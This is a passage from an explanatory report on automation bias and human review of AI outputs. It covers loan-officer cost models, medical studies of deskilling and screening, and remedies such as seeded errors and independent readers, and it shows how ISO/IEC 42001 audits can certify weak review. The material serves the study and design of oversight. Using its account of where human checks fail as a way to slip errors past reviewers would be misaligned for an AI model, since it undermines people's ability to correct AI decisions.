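Suppose the model is wrong on 2 per cent of files and a check finds 70 per cent of errors. An undetected error costs the officer the equivalent of €500 in reprimands and extra work, and a check costs her the equivalent of €10 in time and effort. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.7 × 500, or €7, which is less than €10, so she is better off skipping it.

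The bank loses more from the same error. If a wrongful refusal costs it €5,000 in lost business, complaints and legal risk, the expected benefit of checking a file is 0.02 × 0.7 × 5,000, or €70, so the bank wants the officer to check every file. They disagree because the officer bears the full cost of checking but only a tenth of the loss.

A check is worth making when the model's error rate exceeds c / (d × L), which is 2.9 per cent for the officer and 0.29 per cent for the bank. When the error rate lies between those figures, the bank relies on checks that its staff have a reason to skip. Improving the model can create this conflict, because an officer who had reason to check a model with a 5 per cent error rate loses that reason when the rate falls to 2 per cent.

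Neither calculation includes the applicant's loss. If the model's error rate falls to 0.2 per cent, a check is also worth only €7 to the bank, and it too would rather skip it. But if a wrongful refusal costs the boat repairer €20,000 because she loses a season's work, the check is worth €28 to her. This is an argument for making oversight a legal duty instead of leaving it to the bank's assessment of acceptable risk.

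The formula also helps separate rational reliance from bias. If errors are rare, checks take a lot of work and little depends on the result, a reviewer should rely on the system, even though she will occasionally pass an error she could have caught. An investigator who looks only at that file will see statements she never opened and may call her biased. To judge her fairly, he would have to consider all the correct files on which checking would have wasted her time. Shaw and Nave likewise accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

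A sensible reviewer would also treat some files differently from others. If the officer knows the model is wrong on 20 per cent of applicants with seasonal income, checking one of those files is worth €70 even to her. Skipping the check would be a mistake by her own standards, but she can only avoid it if somebody has told her about the model's weakness.

The calculation only partly explains behaviour. L includes whatever the reviewer cares about, so a doctor who would lie awake over a missed tumour has a large L even if nobody would ever blame her. The formula also doesn't explain why someone would look at contrary evidence and still follow the machine, since by then she has already done the checking. The Greek teachers, for example, had the answer key in front of them. Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that volunteers can become more discerning when accuracy is rewarded and they get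 feedback, but there is little direct evidence that professionals make this calculation.

### Workload, targets and blame

When the officer has a heavy workload, checking one file takes time she needs for others. If she cannot check every file and still meet her target, she has to skip some checks, and skipping them makes her look like a better employee if the bank measures only how many files she closes.

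The experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear. A countdown made the pathologists rely more on the AI's numbers but did not make them abandon correct judgments more often. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a countdown lowered participants' accuracy but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Neither experiment tested a growing workload like the one the software company's reviewers faced.

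Blame can affect a reviewer even after she has found something suspicious. At many organisations, the four possible outcomes would have roughly these consequences for the loan officer:

| | The model was right | The model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed it | Nobody asks about the file | She shares the blame with the bank and the supplier |
| She overrode it | She answers for the decision alone | She prevented an error, and probably nobody notices |

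Let q be her estimate of the chance that the model is wrong after she has read the file. If she thinks only about blame, she will override it when

q × (blame for following a wrong output) > (1 − q) × (blame for overriding a correct one)

If she expects to lose €500 for following a wrong recommendation and €2,000 for overriding a correct one, she will override the model only when q exceeds 80 per cent. An officer who is 70 per cent sure that the refusal is a mistake would still sign it. If the two amounts were reversed, she would override the model as soon as q passed 20 per cent, and many of her overrides would be wrong. The bank can therefore cause over-reliance or under-reliance through how it treats mistakes, without changing the model or her training.

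Record-keeping can unintentionally encourage professionals to accept a model's output. The ICO expects organisations to log each override with its reasons, which helps them learn from disagreements. But if an officer has to write an explanation only when she disagrees with the model, agreeing is less work.

In medicine, fear of blame can push professionals to guard against some errors more than others. If a radiologist dismisses an AI mark that turns out to be a cancer, the hospital's records will show that she overruled a correct warning. If she misses a cancer that the AI also missed, she has a better excuse. Fear of blame would then make her accept false alarms and worry less about unmarked tumours. This may partly explain why second readers in the breast screening study let more than half of the AI's false alarms stand, but they were not asked why.

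The legal cases in the previous sections fit this account only partly. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason when they departed from the recommended default, and many still departed from it, perhaps because their positions were secure enough for them to bear the blame. American lawyers face personal sanctions for signing a filing with invented cases, yet some did not look up the cases they cited. In the cost-of-checking formula, a large L has no effect if the reviewer believes that p is close to zero. Pfefferkorn found that many of these lawyers did not understand that their tools could be wrong, so harsher penalties would do little to make them check.

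### Do reviewers lose the skill to check?

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a factory process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators must watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong. They get little practice at the work, yet the unusual situations they must handle demand more skill than the routine work did.

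Bainbridge also argued that when a computer is used because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, the person checking it cannot easily follow its decisions and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. She warned that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it by hand, which their successors will lack. For the bank, this would mean that its current officers can still assess an application from the statements, but those it hires next year may never have done so.

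She based her argument on industrial plants, and for decades there was little evidence on whether it applied to doctors using AI. Budzyń and colleagues provided some in 2025 with data from four Polish endoscopy centres. In late 2021, these centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The system switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

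The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can develop into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years.

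The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

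Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, fell by 12.1 points, while the two that started at about 22 per cent fell much less. The five female doctors started at 37.5 per cent and the 14 male doctors at 25.2 per cent, and both groups finished at 22.4 per cent.

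Lost skill alone also does not easily explain the results with the AI switched on. In those examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 22.4 per cent without AI in the same period and 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the later patients or working conditions lowered detection in general.

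The timing also raises doubt about whether the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against ordinary changes over time because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. By the same reasoning, using the AI was unlikely to reduce their skills much in that time. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without it, which would be a change in attention and habit. If so, they might recover quickly, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

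A later study found no decline. It followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved in examinations without AI. Those who started lower neither improved significantly nor got worse. The editorial suggests that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, but this is a mistake, because the Polish study included none.

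The newer study is longer, but it comes from one centre, had developers of the AI system on its research team, and included no beginners, the people Bainbridge worried about most. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a much larger American study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, which found that AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. This is good evidence that the AI helps while it is on, but it doesn't show which result is right about what happens when it is off.

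All of these studies counted the growths that doctors found, whereas a reviewer has to notice when the AI is wrong. The two abilities probably overlap, but none of the studies measured the second. If reviewers do lose skill, they would also have less reason to check. If the loan officer's chance of finding an error fell from 70 to 35 per cent, a check worth €7 to her would be worth €3.50. She would then open the statements less often and get even less practice at reading them.

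## When does human review help, and which remedies work?

People who work with an AI system usually do better than they would alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the two working alone. Human review helps most when the reviewer is better at the task than the system, or when the system flags the cases that need attention. Several remedies for automation bias have some support, but none works reliably. In one 2026 trial, warnings about doubtful advice raised physicians' scores, but in another, asking physicians to decide before they saw the AI's answer led to no improvement.

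### Person and machine against the better of the two

Suppose the bank's loan officers judge 80 per cent of applications correctly on their own, the model judges 90 per cent correctly, and officers who see the model's recommendation judge 86 per cent correctly. The model improves the officers' decisions, but the bank would get more applications right by using the model alone. Researchers call the improvement over people alone human augmentation. They use the term human–AI synergy only when the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

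*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by how widely individual results vary, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference, but did worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone, by 0.23.

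Combining people with AI worked better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

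The suggested explanation is that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This would fit the clinical evidence that people resist wrong advice best when they already know the answer. But it is a problem for the bank, because organisations often buy a model because it outperforms their staff, and human review tends to reduce accuracy in those cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. But the two analyses share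 almost no studies, which makes the shared pattern more convincing.

The averages should be read with some caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because each experiment measures them against whichever scored higher alone, the person or the model. That higher score includes some luck, and a bank doesn't know in advance which of the two will do better. Where the law requires human oversight, the bank can't run the model alone, but it can still choose how its officers and its model work together. The arrangements that researchers usually test waste some of the model's accuracy.

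In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was slightly positive, but too uncertain to be strong evidence. The 2026 analysis found better results with some division of labour, although that comparison is exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways.

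### What the Swedish mammography trial did differently

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that dividing work between people and AI can succeed outside a laboratory. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or AI-supported reading.

In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk examinations. About 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

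Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) gives the final results, which concern interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

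| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded, fairly narrowly. Lund University's subtitle, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts but makes the result sound firmer than it is.

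The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening (roughly 338 against 262, calculated from the percentages). Screening can also find cancers that would never have harmed the woman, which raises sensitivity without helping anyone. An expert panel considers the benefit genuine in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

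MASAI does not contradict the meta-analyses, since the trial had no group in which AI read the images alone. It shows augmentation in an unusually demanding test, because the AI group was compared with two specialists and used far fewer specialist hours.

Several features of the workflow probably contributed. The software's score determined how many people read an image, but at least one radiologist read every image, so a low score did not end the examination. Varying the number of readers moved reading time towards the images most likely to show cancer. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in a screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Human readers also had room to improve. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 per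 cent of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

A mark on a mammogram also shows a specialist where to look, and if she wrongly accepts it, the patient comes back for further tests that will usually correct the mistake. The bank does no further checks after it refuses the boat repairer.

The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show which of these features mattered. It also doesn't rule out automation bias. A low score may have made some radiologists less careful, but if so, the gains elsewhere outweighed the loss.

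Data from routine screening programmes support the Swedish result. When Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison assigned women at random, so they don't add much certainty.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

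Most organisations do not have software that can redistribute their reviewers' attention, so many look instead for ways to keep reviewers thinking. The best-known proposal is cognitive forcing, which usually means having reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. If anchoring is part of the problem, already having their own answer should make reviewers less likely to defer to the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, reported early evidence that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

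*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested human review on a hard task, asking 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

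Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they controlled its answers, which were right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

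Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, where participants who had decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the AI first.

This is more troubling because participants in the decide-first group could still do the task. Their initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they gave up correct ones after seeing the AI's. The AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so every answer a participant changed to match the AI's went from right to wrong.

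The 12.5-point gap between the groups is uncertain. It amounts to little more than one recording per person in a block of ten, and each group had 24 people. The spread of the scores implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore good evidence that deciding first did not help much in this setting, but weak evidence that it did harm.

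Few participants realised that the system was failing. Six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Participants in the decide-first group became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no worse.

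Deciding first probably failed because it protects the reviewer's first judgement from anchoring, but not the second, which comes after seeing the machine's answer. It should help a reviewer who would otherwise never look at the evidence, which is the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. It does little for a reviewer who has looked, reached the right answer and then concludes that the machine's answer must be better.

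The experiment was artificial in two important ways. An AI's accuracy rarely drops from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and doctors normally have more information than a recording. A subtler malfunction would probably be harder to notice, but extra information about the patient could make wrong advice easier to reject. Cognitive forcing may still work for other tasks, or for people trained in oversight.

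Deciding first may also be worth the extra time because it leaves a record. The made-up hospital knew that its radiologists had let through 14 of the X-ray assistant's 40 errors. If they had also recorded their own readings first, the hospital could tell in how many of those 14 cases they had abandoned a correct reading, and choose a remedy accordingly.

### Warnings about particular outputs

Reviewers who can't tell when the AI is wrong might do better if they were shown where to look. The Lahore team that ran the trial with 44 physicians tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted as a preprint in June 2026.

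The 72 physicians had all been trained in using AI. As in the first trial, they assessed six cases, but this time everyone received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical test sets, and a traffic light rating the accuracy of each recommendation.

To set the light, the researchers had three language models rate their confidence in each recommendation and averaged the ratings. Two of the models came from other companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but the third was GPT-5.1 itself, according to the trial's registry entry. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

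Physicians with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. The trial tested both cues together, so the average accuracy figure may have contributed to the gain, although the case-by-case light seems more likely to have helped physicians recognise which recommendations to distrust.

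The result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the method works. The rating models were judging errors that the researchers had inserted into otherwise competent advice. In ordinary use, a leading model would make the errors itself, and other models with similar training may well rate them as correct. The physician would then see a green light when a warning is most needed.

A red light on good advice wastes the physician's time and may lead her to reject a correct diagnosis. A green light on bad advice gives her a reason not to check, and could leave her worse off than having no light at all. False assurances also did more damage than false alarms with Liu and Gao's code-reviewing models.

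How good the signal has to be depends on how people react to it. In the hospital example, radiologists corrected 26 of the assistant's 40 errors, or 65 per cent. Suppose that with a warning light they would correct 90 per cent of the errors it flags, but relax and correct only 30 per cent of those it misses.

| Errors the light flags | Corrected among flagged | Corrected among unflagged | Total corrected out of 40 |
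|---|---|---|---|
| No light | – | – | 26 |
| 32 of 40 | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| 20 of 40 | 18 | 6 | 24 |

On these invented figures, the light helps only if it flags more than about 58 per cent of the errors. A hospital can measure that share on past cases before showing the light to anyone.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) offers direct evidence that the quality of an AI's confidence signal matters. It compared AI advisers that were all right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this as the probability that an adviser was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Each increase of 0.1 was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in combined accuracy over the better of the person and the AI alone. This may explain why Vaccaro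 and colleagues found in 2024 that showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, since the effects of good and bad signals can average out to near zero.

A general statement about accuracy is also a signal, and it can go out of date. Participants in the heart-sound trial had an accuracy figure of 96 per cent in mind while the system was getting everything wrong.

### Explanations that are easy to check

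Explanations of an AI's advice have a mixed record. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased AI, and in some other experiments they made wrong advice more persuasive.

In research that Liu and Gao summarise, explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its output is easier than doing the task alone. Suppose an AI legal assistant cites a case and links to a paragraph meant to support its point. A lawyer can read the paragraph in a minute, whereas finding the law herself might take an afternoon. By contrast, a coloured patch on a chest X-ray marks an area the software flagged as suspicious, but to judge whether it is a tumour, the radiologist still has to read the image as she would have without the patch.

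In the previous section's example, checking a file cost the loan officer the equivalent of €10 and was worth €7 to her, so she skipped it. If the model's explanation included the twelve monthly income figures it had used, she might see the seasonal pattern at a glance. If that reduced the cost to €3, the check would be worth making. An explanation that says only "income unstable over recent months" doesn't reduce the cost, and it can give her another reason to skip the check by making her think the model is less likely to be wrong.

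In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro's team, explanations made no significant difference. In the team's 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the paper reports no such link with synergy, where people and AI together outperform either alone. An explanation can therefore help people use good advice while doing little to help them reject bad advice, which is an overseer's job.

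### Training, and finding out who was right

The effect of explanations also seems to depend on whether people learn how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case in any experimental condition. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

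With explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations clearly performed worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, combinations tended to outperform either alone (g = 0.3), but the uncertainty range included zero and there were only 24 results. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that people need feedback to learn when to trust an explanation.

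No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison may reflect other differences between the studies. Still, it suggests that the usual experiments underestimate how well reviewers do after months with a system. This would apply only to reviewers who find out when they were wrong, and many never do. A breast radiologist can learn the result of a biopsy, but a loan officer sees only which approved borrowers fail to repay, not which refused applicants would have repaid.

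The evidence is weaker for training that consists of information about AI. The 44 physicians in Lahore still did worse with flawed advice after 20 hours of it, and the training in Skitka's second experiment reduced only errors of commission. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a lecture followed by a practical exercise with a chatbot for second-year medical students. It notes that little research has evaluated automation bias at that stage of medical training.

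A sensible training course would therefore spend less time warning people about relying too much on a machine and more time on cases the machine got wrong, showing the answer right after each case. This suggestion is inferred from studies that each tested part of the approach, and nobody appears to have compared such a course with an ordinary one in a working office.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors would give reviewers some of the feedback they lack. In response to the heart-sound trial, *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) advises executives to plant errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. The piece is commentary and does not test the idea.

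Plenty of evidence shows that researchers can use planted errors to measure detection, as they did in the Lahore trials and Anthropic's test of permission prompts. But no published trial appears to have compared how many real errors professional reviewers catch when they work with planted errors and how many others catch without them.

Seeding should help somewhat because it gives reviewers feedback and makes errors less rare. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 2 per cent of files and the bank plants errors in another 3 per cent. About one in 20 of the loan officer's files now contains a mistake. If missing a planted error costs her as much as missing a real one, a check is worth €17.50 to her, more than the €10 it costs.

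The heart-sound trial suggests that frequent errors alone aren't enough. By the third block the AI was wrong half the time, yet most participants did not report a change. They apparently received no feedback on their answers. Immediate feedback, as in the airport screening that the EDPS describes, may matter as much as the planted errors.

Seeding can also mislead the bank if the planted mistakes are cruder than the real ones. Reviewers will learn to catch crude mistakes, and the bank will overestimate how well they catch the real ones. If nobody removes a planted error, it becomes a real one, so AESIA would keep planted errors out of live work. The bank can also use seeding in an audit, to test the control rather than to improve the reviewer.

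### A second, independent reader

A second reviewer helps if her mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose each misses 20 out of 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, about four errors will get past both. If 15 of the errors are too well hidden for either to find, at least 15 will get past both, and the second reviewer adds very little. She also adds little if she sees the first reviewer's answer and tends to go along with it.

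Breast screening again has the best record. By most estimates, double reading finds 6 to 15 per cent more cancers than one radiologist reading alone. Each reader interprets the images independently, and a consensus discussion or a third person settles disagreements. This limits the false alarms that a second reader would add. By contrast, Skitka's pairs of students, who shared responsibility for the same task, did no better than students working alone.

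AI can also be the independent reader. ScreenTrustCAD, a breast cancer screening study at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI and with two radiologists plus AI, according to AuntMinnie. The radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the images. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set level, the case went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports in its background section that two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone.

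Independent reading avoids anchoring in the first readings because readers have not seen the AI's answer. The bias can still enter at the consensus conference, where people know what the AI flagged. Independent reading also requires paying for a second person or a second system, and two people who read the same misleading summary of a file are not usefully independent, even if they work separately.

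### Sending people only the selected cases

The opposite approach is to have people review fewer cases in the hope that they review those better. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred checking borderline marks, or the kinds of answer the AI was known to handle badly. The workshops recorded these preferences but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

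In MASAI, software determined which images got a second reader, but a person still read every image. Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a less cautious approach in breast screening, in which no one read the examinations that the AI classed as low risk. The workload fell by more than 60 per cent. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000, but the recall rate also rose by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both stayed stable. According to the published summary, however, the trial did not show that the workflow was as good as double reading within the agreed margin. The extra recalls are a plausible reason.

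An AI can also select by its own uncertainty. In a study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the AI would decide the examinations it was sure about and pass the rest to radiologists, who would read 61.9 per cent of them. Detection came out the same as with standard double reading, at 6.6, and recalls were nearly the same, at 23.6 against 23.9. (The article prints these as percentages, but they must be rates per 1,000 women.)

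In that study, radiologists found an early cancer in one woman whom the AI would have confidently cleared. Any rule that selects only uncertain cases for human review will miss errors like this. The boat repairer's score was far from the cut-off, so a bank that sent officers only borderline files would not have sent them hers.

A bank can catch more of the model's errors by sending its officers, along with the borderline applications, every application from a group that the model is known to handle badly, such as people with seasonal income, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample won't help many individual applicants, but without it the bank can't find out which errors its selection rule misses.

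### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets the number of readers, and a person reads every case | MASAI, a randomised trial with about 106,000 women (Gommers and colleagues) | Sensitivity 80.5% against 73.8%; 44% less reading work; interval cancers no worse | Needs a good risk score; the trial can't show which part of the workflow helped |
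| Deciding first | Randomised trial with 48 physicians and students (Schlicker and colleagues); earlier support in *To Trust or to Think* | No improvement; 52% against 65% in the last block | People abandon correct first answers |
| Warnings about particular outputs | Randomised trial with 72 physicians, a preprint | Scores 7.6 points higher | A false "all clear" can discourage checking; planted errors may be easier to flag than real ones |
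| Explanations | Two meta-analyses (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 and 2026) and a reanalysis (Berger and colleagues) | Mixed; better when checking is easy and people get feedback | Can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Training about automation bias | Skitka's experiment with students | A third fewer errors of commission | No effect on errors of omission |
| Feedback on each case | Comparison across studies (Berger and colleagues) | Better results when combined with explanations | No randomised test; many offices never learn the right answer |
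| Seeded errors | Used to measure detection; no trial as a remedy | Unknown | Planted errors may be cruder than real ones, or slip into live decisions |
| Second, independent reader | Double reading and ScreenTrustCAD in breast screening | More cancers found | Little gain if readers share the task or the same misleading information |
| People read selected cases only | Breast screening trial (Elías-Cabot) and a study of selection by uncertainty (AuntMinnieEurope) | Workload down by about 40 to 65% | Nobody sees the errors the AI is confident about |

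## How can an organisation pass an audit while its reviewers miss errors?

A certification auditor checks whether an organisation's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, largely by sampling records. Those records can be complete and accurate even if reviewers miss most of the AI system's errors, and they can make weak review look diligent. In an example below, loan officers override a model 217 times in a month, yet the bank makes only 23 fewer mistakes than it would have without them.

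### How certification works

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A bank that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits the bank and decides whether to certify it. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent.

Certification bodies for every kind of management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, quotes many of these requirements in its checklist for assessing certification bodies, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

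A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. Its auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions. For example, an auditor who suspects that a bank's loan officers approve everything can raise the concern but cannot tell the bank to start planting errors. These rules protect the auditor's independence, but the bank still pays for the audit, and NABCB's checklist includes finances among the possible threats to impartiality.

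ISO/IEC 42006 also requires each auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and the monitoring and measurement of an AI management system. The audit team as a whole must understand the technical side of the activity it audits and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. These requirements do not include psychology or human factors, so an auditor could meet them all without knowing how to test whether a loan officer notices mistakes.

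### What the auditor sees

Auditors cannot read everything, so they work from samples. Under guidance from Accredia (2011), Italy's accreditation body, on an older edition of ISO/IEC 17021, they confirm at the opening meeting how they will conduct the audit "based on sampling". They can also sample an organisation's sites, but IAS (2021), an American accreditation body, notes that this is not appropriate if the sites do different work.

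The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) includes an annex on audit time, which starts with the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes and then lists factors for adjustment. A credit model can make thousands of decisions with only a few people involved, so a short audit may have to cover many decisions unless the adjustments make up for this.

For human review, the auditor is likely to see records such as these:

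| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role description | The officer has the authority to override the model | Whether she can use it without getting into trouble |
| Training record | She attended a course, and perhaps passed a test | Whether she spots errors in real files |
| Approval log | She acted on every file before the decision went out | Whether she opened the bank statements |
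| Override log | She sometimes disagrees with the model | Whether she disagrees with it in the right cases |

A good auditor would go further and object if the bank relies on human review but has never evaluated it, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to monitor whether their controls work. However, an audit, as the standard defines it, determines how far an organisation meets the audit criteria, and the bank wrote some of those criteria itself. If it aimed only for a reviewer to approve every refusal, the log will show that it succeeded. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires AI objectives to be measurable only "if practicable", so a bank could also choose an objective too vague to test.

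### What a certificate attests

A certificate means that a certification body audited the management system within a stated scope and found that it conformed to the standard. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17021-1* page calls such certification "one means of providing assurance" that an organisation has implemented a system for managing the relevant aspects of its work. The certificate does not cover the accuracy of the AI system or of its reviewers.

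The insurance rules in ISO/IEC 42006 also distinguish between the management system and the product. Certification bodies need insurance for damage that arises when a client breaches its organisational obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, and a note adds that this "is not product liability". AI products are certified separately under ISO/IEC 17065, although ISO's final draft allows a product scheme to reuse the management-system certificate and avoid duplicate tests.

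Some large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for named services, including its Bedrock platform, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. A bank that builds its credit model on a certified developer's technology learns something from the certificate about how the developer runs its business. But the certificate doesn't cover the bank's loan officers, so the bank can't use it to judge how well they check the model's output.

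### 217 overrides a month

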